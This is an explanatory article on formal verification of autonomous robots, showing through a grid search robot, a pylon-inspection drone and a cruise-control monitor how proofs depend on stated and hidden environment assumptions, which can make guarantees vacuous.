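# How safety guarantees for robots depend on the model of the environment

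## What a safety proof for a robot says and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to prove that a system has a stated property, for instance that a robot arm never moves while a person is inside its fence. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey of how researchers apply these methods to robots, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone cannot establish that such machines are correct, because the machines depend heavily on software that makes its own decisions in places where mistakes hurt people. A proof covers every situation in a model, which is far more than anyone can try in tests, provided that the model resembles the machine and the place where it works. Verification of this kind is "only as good as the model of the system", according to a slide in the lecture *Quest for correctness*.

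The model of a robot has two parts, the agent and the environment. The agent is the part that engineers want to check, usually the program that makes the decisions. The environment is everything else, including walls, rubble, people and often the robot's own sensors and motors. Engineers choose where to divide the two, based largely on how much work verification would take. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, a Liverpool computer scientist, explains that verifying a very large agent is likely to be infeasible, so he and his colleagues keep the agent as small as possible. Anything they leave out becomes part of the environment, and somebody has to describe it or make an assumption about it.

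### A robot that searches a grid

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues work through a small example in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (preprint 2013, journal version 2016). A robot searches for a survivor in the ruins of a building after an earthquake. The floor is a three-by-three grid, the human is somewhere on it, and the robot's sensor detects the human only when both are in the same square. The robot is programmed to pick an unchecked square, go there, and mark it as empty if the sensor detects nobody. It repeats this until it sees the human or has marked every square as empty, and then it may leave.

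The program stores statements that it treats as true, such as "this square is empty". These are called beliefs, and they can be wrong. The only information the program receives from outside is the sensor's report of whether there is a human in the current square. A piece of incoming information like this is called a percept.

Dennis and colleagues check the program with model checking. As Merz explains in the tutorial *Model Checking*, a model checker takes a description of a system, usually one with finitely many states, and a property the system should have. It searches the system's possible runs and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. The checker that Dennis and colleagues use executes the real decision program instead of a simplified copy, so the agent half of their model is about as faithful as it could be. They had to invent the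 environment half. Whenever the program requests percepts, the checker tries both answers, "human" and "no human", and follows each to its end.

Stating the properties takes some notation. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of moments, and four operators do most of the work:

- ○p, "next p": p holds at the next moment.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later moment.
- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later moment.
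- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

Many authors, including Merz, write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □. The operators can be combined, so □◇p means that p holds infinitely often, and ◇□p means that from some moment on, p always holds. The remaining signs are those of ordinary logic: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ⇒ for "if … then" and ⇔ for "if and only if". Dennis and colleagues add an operator B for belief, so B human means "the robot believes that it sees a human".

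They verified two properties that matter here. The leaving property is

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)),

or in words: whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. The coverage property is

□¬B human ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2)),

which means that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will sooner or later believe itself to have been in each of the nine squares.

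The leaving property is a safety property. Such properties state that "nothing bad ever happens", as the textbook chapter *An introduction to model checking* puts it. The coverage property is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. The chapter gives the example of a lift, which must never travel beyond its top floor (safety) and must eventually answer every call (liveness). A finite recording is enough to show a safety violation, because the violation happens at a definite moment. Liveness is harder to refute, because the lift might still come however long somebody has waited. A counterexample therefore has to be an endless run, typically a loop.

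### From belief to rescue

Neither property mentions where the human actually is. Both concern the robot's beliefs, and a rescue service would want to know whether the robot finds the survivor. Dennis and colleagues get there by adding three assumptions about the environment:

- Correct sensors: at every moment, the robot believes it sees the human if and only if the two are in the same square.
- Correct movement: at every moment and for every square, the robot believes it is in that square if and only if it really is.
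- A stationary human: there is one square in which the human is at every moment.

These and the coverage property imply that the robot eventually finds the human, where "finds" means that both are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human.

1. Either the robot at some moment believes it sees the human, or it never does.
2. If it does, then correct sensors put the two in the same square at that moment. The robot has found the human.
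3. If it never does, the coverage property applies, and the robot eventually believes itself to be in each square, including the one where the human lies.
4. By correct movement, it really is in that square at that moment.
5. The human has not moved, so both are there together.
6. By correct sensors, the robot now believes it sees the human. That contradicts the supposition in step 3, so only step 2 remains.

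Dennis and colleagues also gave the premises to an automatic theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, which confirmed the conclusion for the nine-square grid. The deduction is sound, but it relies on the assumptions for everything that connects the robot's beliefs to the building. The model checker supplied only one line, the coverage property.

Dennis and colleagues stress that the proof works only if the human stays still. A grid of two squares is enough to see why.

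| Moment | Robot | Human | Sensor report | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | right | no human | left square is empty |
| 1 | right | left | no human | right square is empty, so the area is empty |
| 2 | leaves | left | none | none |

The human walks left while the robot goes right. Moves on this grid are jumps, so the two cannot meet on the way. The sensor and motors work without error. The robot has visited every square, as the coverage property requires, and it leaves believing the area is empty, as the leaving property allows. Every verified property holds throughout this run, even though the survivor is still in the building.

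Assuming that the human moves about for a while and then stays still, which in LTL means replacing □ with ◇□, would not help either. In the table, the human settles at moment 1 in a square to which the robot never returns. The theorem does not need total stillness, though. It is enough that the human never steps into a square the robot has already checked, because when the robot reaches the last unchecked square, an undetected human must be there. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a paper on verifying systems that contain AI components, recommends looking for the weakest assumptions that still guarantee the property, and for assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. A robot that senses only its own square could not monitor whether the human stays still or keeps out of checked squares.

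### Models with too many behaviours and models with too few

The leaving property needed no assumption about the human because the percept model of Dennis and colleagues is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every run that can occur in reality. A model checker that confirms a property has confirmed it for every run in the model, so a property confirmed in an over-approximation also holds in reality. Whatever the building contains, and however badly the sensor works, each request for percepts returns "human" or "no human", and the checker has tried both at every turn. A broken sensor therefore cannot make the program violate the leaving property.

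Suppose an engineer had modelled the human as stationary. The checker would have correctly confirmed that a robot with working sensors and motors finds the human in every run of the model, but those runs would not have included the one in the table. When a model leaves out some behaviours of the real environment, a successful check does not cover them, and they may well be the dangerous ones.

A single model can be permissive in one respect and restrictive in another. Merz's tutorial gives an example from cryptography, a protocol by Needham and Schroeder with which two parties, Alice and Bob, establish a shared secret. Merz lets the intruder intercept, store, replay or compose messages in any order. Within a fraction of a second, the model checker finds a run in which Bob mistakes the intruder for Alice, a flaw that researchers first discovered, also by model checking, some 17 years after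 the protocol was published. To keep the search feasible, however, Merz limits Alice and Bob to one session each and the intruder's memory to one message. The checker finds no further attack after the protocol is repaired, but Merz warns that this does not prove the protocol correct, since an attack that needs several interfering sessions could not appear in the model.

An environment model that allows behaviour the real world rules out can produce false alarms. When the checker tests whether the robot eventually sees the human, for example, it will return a counterexample in which the sensor reports "no human" for ever. That run cannot happen if the human is lying still and the sensor works. Liveness properties are affected most, because an environment model that allows anything also allows runs in which whatever the robot is waiting for never happens. Dennis and colleagues call such results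 "false negatives". They also describe the reverse case, in which engineers model the physical system in detail but let the decision-making do anything, so the checker reports errors in states that the actual decision program would have ruled out.

Assumptions remove false alarms by excluding runs from the model. Assuming stationarity excludes runs in which a human wanders, and assuming correct sensors excludes runs in which a sensor fails to detect something. But we are then no longer assured that the model contains everything that can really happen. Dennis and colleagues therefore check the program against the permissive environment first, and only afterwards add assumptions as separate logical statements. They object that in large, detailed models of the world, the assumptions end up deep inside the code, where users, and sometimes even the modellers, can't find them.

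The same method extends to a second robot, which lifts rubble. For the searcher, the lifter and the radio link are both part of the environment. Dennis and colleagues verify separately that the searcher sends a message once it believes it has found the human, and that the lifter, if it receives such a message, eventually believes the human is free. To combine the two results, they must also assume that every message sent eventually arrives. In a more realistic version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report the area clear. Nobody can then prove that the lifter will ever believe the human is free, because the sensors might never report this. They can still prove that the lifter will form the intention to free the human, or already believes the human is free. To recover the stronger result, they must make the strong assumption that an intention to free the human is always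 eventually followed by the belief that the rubble is gone.

### When the assumptions are false

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, give the general pattern a compact form. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is a property established of a model, from an operational guarantee, a property of the real system in its real surroundings. Let w be the real system and e the conditions in which it operates; let m be the model and x whatever data or trained components went into the design. Write u for all four together, A for the assumption, Ĝ for the abstract guarantee and G for the operational one. With ⊨ for "satisfies", the relation is

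(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

If the model has the abstract property, and the assumption holds for this model and this reality, then the real system has the operational property.

The assumption A refers to all four items because it has to connect them. For the search robot, it must include more than the three formulas above. The real floor must divide into nine squares so that the sensor covers all of whichever square the robot is in. The software that runs the program must poll the sensor often enough to detect the human before the robot leaves that square. Dennis and colleagues write down the assumptions their deduction uses, which is more than many do, but formulas about a grid cannot express that the building is like the grid.

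Logicians count a statement "if A, then G" as false only when A is true and G is false, so if A is false, the statement is true whatever the robot does. The theorem about the search robot therefore remains true in the building where the survivor walks about, but it gives no information there. A guarantee that is true only because its assumptions do not hold is called a vacuous guarantee, and a reader cannot recognize one from its wording alone. The robot may still succeed, because the survivor may walk into it.

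In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. If a proof assumes that the human is always in the left square and also always in the right one, a theorem prover can derive both that the robot finds the human and that it never does. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by defining an assumption as a statement that is both satisfiable (some configuration makes it true) and falsifiable (some configuration makes it false). The second condition excludes phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably", which no event could contradict. Model checkers also offer some protection against contradictory assumptions. Merz mentions sanity checks, which use the tool to confirm that certain runs are possible.

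Satisfiable assumptions can still be false at the site. In the program that Dennis and colleagues print, the robot records its new position before it calls the motors, so during the move its recorded position is a square it has not reached. Taken literally, the "correct movement" assumption is then false during every move, and the theorem is vacuous for any robot that needs time to travel. One can repair this by treating the update and the move as a single moment in the logic, but that is itself an assumption about timing, and it excludes, for example, a robot that gets stuck halfway.

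### Checking beliefs instead of outcomes

The traditional safety requirement is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues propose verifying □B¬bad instead, which they describe as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Their description is weaker than the formula. B¬bad requires the robot to believe that nothing bad is happening, but a robot with no information on the matter, such as one with no sensors, would also fit the description.

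The advantage is that the check covers only the program and its possible inputs, so it needs no model of the physical world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give two reasons for settling for this. First, nobody can model the real world precisely, so nobody can be certain what an action will bring about. Second, we judge people in much the same way, calling their conduct safe if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. On this view, it is most important to establish that a robot never knowingly chooses danger. They state this as a requirement that an agent never intend a goal it believes will eventually lead to something bad.

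A robot with false beliefs can pass this test and still do harm. The two-square robot is an example if "bad" means abandoning a living person in the ruins. When it leaves, it believes the area is empty, so it believes it is abandoning nobody.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that the search robot could be wrong, for example if rubble hides a survivor from its sensors. They argue that this does not make the system incorrect, because it decided as well as its information allowed. Dennis and colleagues also state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide the task into two analyses, one of whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs and one of how accurate and reliable those beliefs are, and they claim to have done only the first.

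This is a fair statement of scope, and it has practical value. After an accident, investigators could tell a program that ignored a known danger from one that received bad data, and the two call for different remedies. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also point out that safety cases for aircraft usually just assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas a decision program can be inspected. The comparison with pilots is limited, however, because aviation authorities test their eyesight too. Deriving □¬bad from □B¬bad requires a further premise, □(B¬bad ⇒ ¬bad), namely that whenever the robot believes nothing bad is happening, the belief is true. For the search robot, this premise rested on three assumptions that the model checker did not examine: the sensors were correct, the robot moved correctly, and the human stayed still.

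## An inspection drone checked against written assumptions

Formal models of robots often ignore the environment or treat it as static and known in advance, as Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher observed in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018). Neither approach suits a drone that flies outdoors around electricity pylons, and its surroundings do not divide into nine squares like the search robot's floor. Dinh and Holvoet (2020), in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, write assumptions about the surroundings in LTL instead of building a detailed model, and check the drone's decision program against those assumptions. They argue that a simple model such as a grid contains many unstated assumptions, while a written list shows the conditions under which the program is correct.

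The program runs on a commercial drone, a DJI Matrice 100, according to *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions* (2020), an experience report by the same authors.

### Where the agent ends

Information passes through the drone in stages, and Dinh and Holvoet assign each stage to the agent or to the environment.

| Stage | Example | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | a satellite signal | environment |
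| Perception software | "14.2 metres to the next point" | environment |
| Discretisers | "point not reached" | agent |
| Decision program and its actions | "fly to the next point" | agent |
| Motion planning and control | a flight path and motor commands | environment |
| Motors | spinning rotors | environment |

Most of the drone therefore counts as environment, for practical reasons. Perception software is often a black box. Motion planning solves complicated optimization problems over continuous quantities, which are hard to describe formally. Raw sensor data have no meaning that a formula could use, and motor commands make sense only together with a model of how the aircraft moves. Discretisers, which turn measurements into symbols for the decision program, are different, because engineers can read their logic and formalize it. (Dinh and Holvoet call them "monitors", a word that other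 authors use for programs that watch a running robot.)

Earlier work usually treated the discretisers as part of the environment, separate from the decision program, so its assumptions were about symbols such as "battery ok". Suppose an engineer mistakenly sets the low-battery threshold to 3 per cent instead of 30. Under this approach, somebody will assume that "battery ok" means the drone has enough charge to fly home, and that assumption hides the mistake. If the discretiser is instead part of the agent, the assumptions are about the charge itself, and the model checker applies the faulty threshold to it.

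Even with the new line, a formula about the drone's distance from its landing place refers to the distance that the perception software reports, which may differ from the true distance. If the position estimate is 20 metres off, the drone can satisfy the formula while landing on a road.

### The policy and the discretisers

The decision program is in effect a large lookup table, which Dinh and Holvoet call a decision-making policy. It has state variables S₁, …, Sₙ, each with finitely many values, a set A of actions, and a function

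π : S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → P(A),

where P(A) is the set of all subsets of A. For every combination of values, π gives the set of actions to execute, which may be empty.

The experience report illustrates this with a small policy. Its three variables record whether the drone is flying or landed, whether it has reached its destination, and whether the battery is above a threshold. The eight combinations reduce to three rules:

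- Take off if landed, with the destination not reached and the battery above the threshold.
- Fly to the point if flying, with the destination not reached and the battery above the threshold.
- Land if flying, with the destination reached or the battery below the threshold.

The drone's full policy has 16 variables, 221,184 combinations and 17 actions. Checking the complete table would take a lot of computation, so Dinh and Holvoet condense it in the same way, with an algorithm that finds a compact formula for each action. The drone updates its variables at a fixed rate, for example every 100 milliseconds.

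A discretiser supplies the value of one variable. Formally it is a tuple (I, S, s_init, δ), where I is the set of inputs, S the finite set of values, s_init the initial value and

δ : I × S → S

the rule that gives the next value from the latest input and the current value. The battery discretiser has three values:

- ok, if battery ≥ low threshold;
- low, if critical threshold ≤ battery < low threshold;
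- critical, if battery < critical threshold.

Here the value depends only on the latest reading, but other discretisers need a memory. The one for manual control switches to "on" when the operator asks to take over and stays on until the operator hands control back. Another uses a counter, point_index, which starts at 0 and goes up by one when the distance to the current inspection point is 0. The drone visits the points in a fixed order, and an inspection with three points is complete when the counter reaches 3.

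Without assumptions, the battery reading can jump from critical to ok in mid-air. Real batteries don't recharge in flight, but allowing the jump is a safe over-approximation.

### Three properties and what they need

Dinh and Holvoet print three properties. The drone lands only at its landing location:

□(altitude = 0 ⇒ distance_to_landing_location = 0).

It flies only after the operator has given the start command:

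□(altitude > 0 ⇒ once(mission_start)),

where once(p) means that p was true in at least one earlier time step. And it eventually visits every inspection point:

◇(point_index = 3).

The model checker, nuXmv, tests each property in the form φ_assumptions ⇒ φ_property. It searches for a run that satisfies all the assumptions but violates the property.

Several of the assumptions describe what the drone's actions do to the world, since the motors and the air are both outside the agent. Writing next(x) for the value of x at the next time step, they are:

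- Start: the drone begins on the ground at its landing location, so altitude = 0 ∧ distance_to_landing_location = 0 at the first moment.
- Ascent: taking off increases the altitude, □(take_off ⇒ next(altitude) > altitude).
- Descent: the drone reaches the ground only by executing the landing action, □((altitude > 0 ∧ next(altitude) = 0) ⇒ land).
- Movement: the drone changes location only in the air, and only while it is flying to a point, flying to the landing location or under manual control. With "moved" for "some distance differs at the next step", this is □(moved ⇒ ((go_to_point ∨ go_to_landing_location ∨ manual_control) ∧ altitude > 0)).

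The landing property holds at the first moment because of the start assumption, and a drone on the ground cannot move away because of the movement assumption. When a flying drone touches down, the descent assumption implies that it was executing "land". The property therefore holds if the policy executes "land" only at the landing location and never together with a movement action. The model checker can verify this condition from the policy and the discretisers, without a model of wind or rotors.

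However, the descent assumption excludes every run in which the drone reaches the ground in some other way, such as after a rotor failure or a collision with the pylon. The theorem that the drone always lands at its landing location therefore covers only runs in which it does not crash.

The four assumptions are not enough for the start-command property. Taking off increases the altitude, but the formulas also allow the altitude to increase for another reason, such as a technician picking the drone up. The experience report states the missing assumption in words, namely that the drone changes between flying and landed only by taking off or landing. One could write the missing half as □((altitude = 0 ∧ next(altitude) > 0) ⇒ take_off). The framework paper omits some of its assumptions for lack of space, so the full set may well contain such a formula.

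The third property is a liveness property and depends on other people's cooperation. The operator must eventually configure the mission (◇configure_mission), must eventually start it (◇mission_start) and must never abort it (□¬mission_abort). Dinh and Holvoet also assume that from some moment on, nothing blocks the drone. If d is the distance to the next unvisited point, a formula with this meaning is

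◇□((go_to_point ∧ point_index < 3) ⇒ next(d) < d),

or in words: from some moment on, whenever the drone is flying to a point, each step brings it closer.

### From counterexamples to assumptions

Nobody could be expected to think of all these conditions in advance. Dinh and Holvoet therefore begin with no assumptions at all, so that every variable can take any value at every step. The model checker returns a counterexample, and they look for an assumption that excludes it, add that assumption and run the check again. They repeat this until the checker confirms the property. They don't print their counterexamples, but for the landing property the sequence could look like this:

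| Check | Counterexample | Assumption added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone starts on the ground in a field. | Start |
| 2 | The parked drone is suddenly 40 metres away. | Movement |
| 3 | The drone hovers beside a pylon, and a moment later its altitude is 0. | Descent |
| 4 | none | none |

The counterexamples revealed possible failures that the designers had not thought of. This may be the most useful result of the exercise, because it holds even if no one proves the final theorem. The third counterexample, for instance, shows that the landing property depends on the drone not falling out of the sky.

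A model checker can show that a run violates the property, but the engineer has to judge whether that run can happen, and may be tempted to exclude it simply because it prevents the proof from succeeding. In the experience report, the drone must notify its operator when, for example, the battery is low or the obstacle detection has failed. It cannot do this without a communication link, so one of the listed assumptions is that the link is never lost. Another engineer might instead have weakened the requirement to let the drone either notify the operator or fly home. If the policy had passed that check, the guarantee would have covered flights on which the link fails.

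### Assumptions that contradict each other

The procedure can also end in a false success. Suppose one engineer, working on the third property, sees a counterexample in which the drone keeps returning home to recharge, and adds the assumption that the battery never runs low, □(battery ≥ low threshold). A colleague working on the notifications wants the check to include a low battery, and adds the assumption that the battery runs low at some point, ◇(battery < low threshold). No run satisfies both assumptions, so the model checker now confirms that the drone visits every point, and it would confirm any other property too.

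Only the last assumption added can introduce a contradiction of this kind. Each counterexample is a run that satisfies every assumption made so far, which proves that those assumptions are consistent. When the checker finds no more counterexamples, there is no such proof for the final set. The checker reports success whether the last assumption excluded exactly the unrealistic runs or every run.

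A sanity check like those Merz mentions can distinguish the two. The engineer uses the checker to try to prove φ_assumptions ⇒ false, hoping that the proof fails with a counterexample, which is a run in which all the assumptions hold. Trying to prove that the drone never leaves the ground, φ_assumptions ⇒ □(altitude = 0), is a better check because the counterexample should show a flight that the engineer can inspect. The framework paper describes no test of this kind.

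Assumptions that are consistent with each other can still conflict with the policy. Suppose engineers keep the descent assumption and also assume that every flight ends on the ground. If the policy never executes "land", no run in which the drone flies satisfies both assumptions. The checker then confirms the landing property by considering only runs in which the drone stays parked. An agent's actions can also make its own assumptions false, which is a particular danger when software generates the controller from those assumptions.

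### Real numbers or whole numbers

Distances and battery levels are continuous, and nuXmv can represent them as real numbers. The model then has infinitely many states, and Dinh and Holvoet explain that the tool relies on extensions of bounded model checking, which searches for counterexamples up to a chosen length. The search misses any longer counterexamples. Representing each quantity as an integer within fixed limits instead makes the model finite, so the check can be complete, but the model then describes the world less precisely.

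For liveness properties, a larger bound does not always help. The search has to represent an endless counterexample by a finite path. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* explains that the path can either stand for all its possible continuations or return to an earlier state and so describe a loop. In a finite system, a violated LTL formula always has a counterexample that ends in a loop. According to *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016), this does not carry over directly to systems with infinitely many states.

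For example, suppose a drone starts 1 metre from an inspection point and halves its distance at every step, so that the distance after n steps is 1/2ⁿ metres. Every step brings the drone closer, so the assumption that nothing blocks it holds. But the distance never reaches 0, so point_index never increases and the inspection never ends. No distance occurs twice, so the run contains no loop, and a search for loops will not find it, whatever the bound. If the distance is instead an integer between 0 and 100, it can decrease at most 100 times before it reaches 0. This counterexample therefore does not exist in the integer model, and the checker correctly confirms the property for that model. Dinh and Holvoet do not discuss this case, and an assumption they did not print may exclude it.

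A real drone does not need to reach a distance of exactly 0. If it counts a point as visited within 1 centimetre, the run above succeeds after seven steps. But this tolerance does not guarantee arrival, because the distances could instead be 2, 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ metres and so on, which decrease for ever without falling below 1 metre. The guarantee needs an assumption about minimum progress. If the drone gets at least 5 centimetres closer at every step until it arrives, it covers 10 metres in at most 200 steps.

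Rounding distances to whole metres causes a different problem. A drone that flies at 1 metre per second and updates its variables every 100 milliseconds moves 10 centimetres per update, so its rounded distance stays the same for about ten updates. The assumption that every step brings the drone closer is then false in normal flight, and a proof that relies on it is vacuous for that drone, unless one step of the model stands for a longer time.

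nuXmv confirmed all the properties in both models within a few seconds. For the model with real numbers, this may mean only that the search found no counterexample within its bound.

### How far the evidence goes

Dinh and Holvoet present the framework as a first demonstration, with one drone and three inspection points. They leave for future work how the size of the environment affects the run time. The experience report compares five model checkers on the drone's policy, but it models the environment with variables that are already discrete.

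With a reduced policy of 64 combinations, all five tools found counterexamples when assumptions were missing. With the full policy and all necessary assumptions, ProB, SPIN and TLC could not confirm any property within 20 minutes. NuSMV, which represents sets of states symbolically instead of listing them, took less than a second for each property. Alloy took between one and about four seconds, but it searched only for counterexamples of up to 50 steps. So the size of the policy need not be an obstacle, though these tests did not include distances or altitudes.

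The larger gap is that neither paper reports testing the assumptions in flight. A flight log could show how often the communication link fails, or whether the drone gets closer to its target at every step. Without such data, we know the conditions under which the program is correct, but not how often real pylon inspections meet them.

### Assumptions in restricted English

Dinh and Holvoet concede that writing complicated assumptions in LTL takes expert knowledge. The people who know most about a robot's surroundings often lack that expertise. *RoboWorld* (Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) offers them a restricted form of English that software can translate into mathematics. A user can write that the robot starts at the origin, or that a target is at least 1 metre away.

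RoboWorld complements RoboChart, a diagram notation in which engineers draw robot software as state machines. A RoboChart model lists the services that the software needs from the robot's body, such as an event "fire detected" or an operation "go home", without specifying how sensors and motors provide them. The separate RoboWorld document contains assumptions about the robot and its environment, and mappings that connect each service to the physical world. In one mapping for a firefighting drone, the operation "go to building" sets the drone's velocity to 1 metre per second towards the building. The resulting model represents every environment that fits the document, with continuous time and movement.

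Baxter and colleagues demonstrate the benefit on a rescue drone. They generated 21 sequences of events from faulty variants of its software model to use as tests. In 13 of them, the drone detected its target before leaving the starting point. The document required the target to be at least 1 metre from the starting point, so a model checker could discard all 13 as impossible. After two more rounds of generating and filtering, 19 usable tests remained. The assumptions saved testers from wasted work here, but a false assumption would just as easily remove tests that matter.

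The language also has defaults, and not all of them are cautious. If a document does not mention where the robot starts, the robot can start anywhere. But if it does not mention wind or rain, there is none. An author who forgets about wind has therefore assumed still air without writing it down, which is the kind of hidden assumption a written list should prevent.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep checking a robot's safety assumptions after it is deployed. It applies RoboChart and the probabilistic model checker PRISM to a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility. The robot slows down when the radiation exceeds one threshold and stops to await recovery when it exceeds a higher one. Labels in the robot's assurance case, the structured argument that it is safe, mark claims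 that depend on assumptions about sensors or control. While the robot operates, a program is meant to monitor these assumptions and reopen a claim when its assumption fails. So far, the team has worked out only the design-time part of this scheme, on an illustrative scenario.

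## A cruise control whose assumptions are checked while it drives

An assumption monitor is a program that watches a running robot and reports when an environment assumption fails. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, built one for a car's cruise control and ran it in a motorway simulator. They wrote their assumptions down once and generated both the monitor and the environment model for the proof from them.

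The agent is the cruise control's decision program. As with the search robot, the model checker executes the program itself. Everything else is environment, including the discretiser, which supplies four percepts:

- safe: it is safe to accelerate.
- at_speed_limit: the car has reached the speed limit.
- driver_accelerates: the driver is pressing the accelerator.
- driver_brakes: the driver is pressing the brake.

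The program is meant to bring the car to the speed limit. It accelerates if "safe" is present and the driver is using neither pedal, and it brakes when "safe" disappears. It also blocks the driver from accelerating unless "safe" is present.

### Structured and unstructured environments

Whenever the program requests percepts, the model checker can supply any combination of the four. This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, any of which can follow any other, and each additional percept doubles the number. Ferrando and colleagues call this an unstructured environment because it makes no assumption about how the world behaves. It is an over-approximation.

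A structured environment leaves out combinations or sequences that the engineers consider impossible. The one for the cruise control follows two rules:

- Pedal rule: the driver accelerates only when it is safe.
- Speed-limit rule: the car reaches the speed limit only if the driver has accelerated at some earlier time.

The pedal rule removes four of the 16 combinations. The speed-limit rule removes more, until the driver first presses the accelerator.

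Ferrando and colleagues explain the speed-limit rule as meaning that a car must have accelerated before it reaches the limit, but the rule as written refers to the driver's pedal, not to the program's own "accelerate" action. A cruise control is supposed to reach the limit without the driver pressing the pedal. If the driver has not touched the pedal since monitoring began, a car that reaches the limit under cruise control breaks the rule even though it is driving normally. Their notation could have expressed the intended rule just as easily.

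The property to be proved is

□(B safe ⇒ □◇(B safe ∨ B braking)).

This means that once the car has believed that it is safe, then from any later moment, it will eventually believe that it is safe or that it is braking. The first condition is needed because the program brakes only when the belief "safe" disappears, so a car that never held that belief would never start to brake. The property sets no deadline for braking and, like the search robot's properties, concerns beliefs rather than outcomes.

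| Environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Structured | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |

In 2018, the same team reported earlier versions of this experiment, with slightly different rules, in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* and *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*. In all three versions, the structured environment had 34 to 40 per cent as many states as the unstructured one.

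The program passed in both environments. Its proof therefore doesn't need the two rules, which only save computing time.

### An assumption that hides a crash

Ferrando and colleagues then criticize their own program because they think an automated car should not be able to override its driver. They remove the restrictions, so the modified program lets the driver accelerate in unsafe conditions and does not brake against the driver's wishes.

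In the unstructured environment, the modified program violates the property, because the driver can keep accelerating forever after conditions become unsafe, and then the car never brakes. The property holds in the structured environment, where drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. But when the team ran the modified program in the simulator, they could cause a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions.

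| Program | Unstructured environment | Structured environment |
|---|---|---|
| Original, overrides the driver | passes | passes |
| Modified, never overrides the driver | fails | passes |

Dinh and Holvoet's method for the inspection drone relies on engineers to judge whether a counterexample can happen in reality. Here it clearly can, because drivers do sometimes accelerate when they shouldn't. The pedal rule only shortened the check of the original program, but it made the checker approve the modified program, which is rightly rejected without the rule. The checker's output doesn't distinguish the two cases, so an engineer also has to run the check without the assumption, which may be impossible for larger programs.

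### One description for the proof and the monitor

Engineers write the rules in a small language with three kinds of constraint. A "when" constraint requires one percept to be present whenever another is, as in "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe". A "before" constraint requires one event to precede another, and a "cause" constraint requires an action to produce a certain percept. A compiler translates the rules into a trace expression, a formula describing a set of event sequences. The events are the appearance and disappearance of percepts and the agent's actions.

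Trace expressions have seven basic forms:

- ε is the empty sequence.
- e : τ is the event e followed by a sequence that fits τ. (In general, e can be a set of events, any of which will do.)
- τ₁ · τ₂ is a sequence that fits τ₁ followed by one that fits τ₂.
- τ₁ ∨ τ₂ is a sequence that fits at least one of the two.
- τ₁ ∧ τ₂ is a sequence that fits both.
- τ₁ | τ₂ is a sequence that fits τ₁ interleaved with one that fits τ₂.
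- E ≫ τ is a sequence that fits τ once all events outside the set E have been ignored.

An expression can also refer to itself, which allows it to describe endless sequences. With + for "appears", − for "disappears" and "acc" for driver_accelerates, the pedal rule becomes three expressions that refer to each other:

W₁ = (+safe : W₂) ∨ (−safe : W₁) ∨ (−acc : W₁)

W₂ = (+acc : W₃) ∨ (−safe : W₁) ∨ (+safe : W₂) ∨ (−acc : W₂)

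W₃ = (−acc : W₂) ∨ (+acc : W₃) ∨ (+safe : W₃)

W₁ applies when it is unsafe and the driver is not accelerating, W₂ when it is safe and the driver is not accelerating, and W₃ when it is safe and the driver is accelerating. W₁ has no branch for +acc, so the driver is not allowed to start accelerating while it is unsafe.

For the proof, the compiler generates a Java program that supplies the model checker with every combination of percepts the rules permit. While the car drives, a monitor keeps track of the current expression. When an event arrives, the monitor looks for a branch that begins with it and moves to the expression after the colon. If no branch does, the monitor reports a violation.

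W₃ also has no branch for −safe, so the rule does not allow conditions to become unsafe while the driver is accelerating. It therefore restricts other road users as well as the driver. If another car cuts in while the driver is accelerating, even a driver who reacts immediately will release the pedal only after "safe" has disappeared, and the monitor will report a violation.

The environment model supplies percepts as a set, so "safe" and driver_accelerates can disappear in the same step, which the rules permit. The monitor, however, receives the two disappearances one after the other and rejects them if "safe" goes first. Ferrando and colleagues have not yet proved that the generated environment model matches the trace expression, and list this as future work. Here the mismatch causes only a false alarm. The opposite mismatch would be worse, because if the monitor accepted a sequence that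 the model lacked, the car could operate under conditions the proof doesn't cover without any warning.

### A violation, event by event

For the modified program, Ferrando and colleagues print the error message that the monitor produces when the driver accelerates in unsafe conditions. A drive that leads to it could look like this:

| Event | Expression before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The road is clear, and "safe" appears | W₁ | W₂ |
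| The driver presses the accelerator | W₂ | W₃ |
| The driver releases it | W₃ | W₂ |
| The car nears a slow lorry, and "safe" disappears | W₂ | W₁ |
| The driver presses the accelerator again | W₁ | violation |

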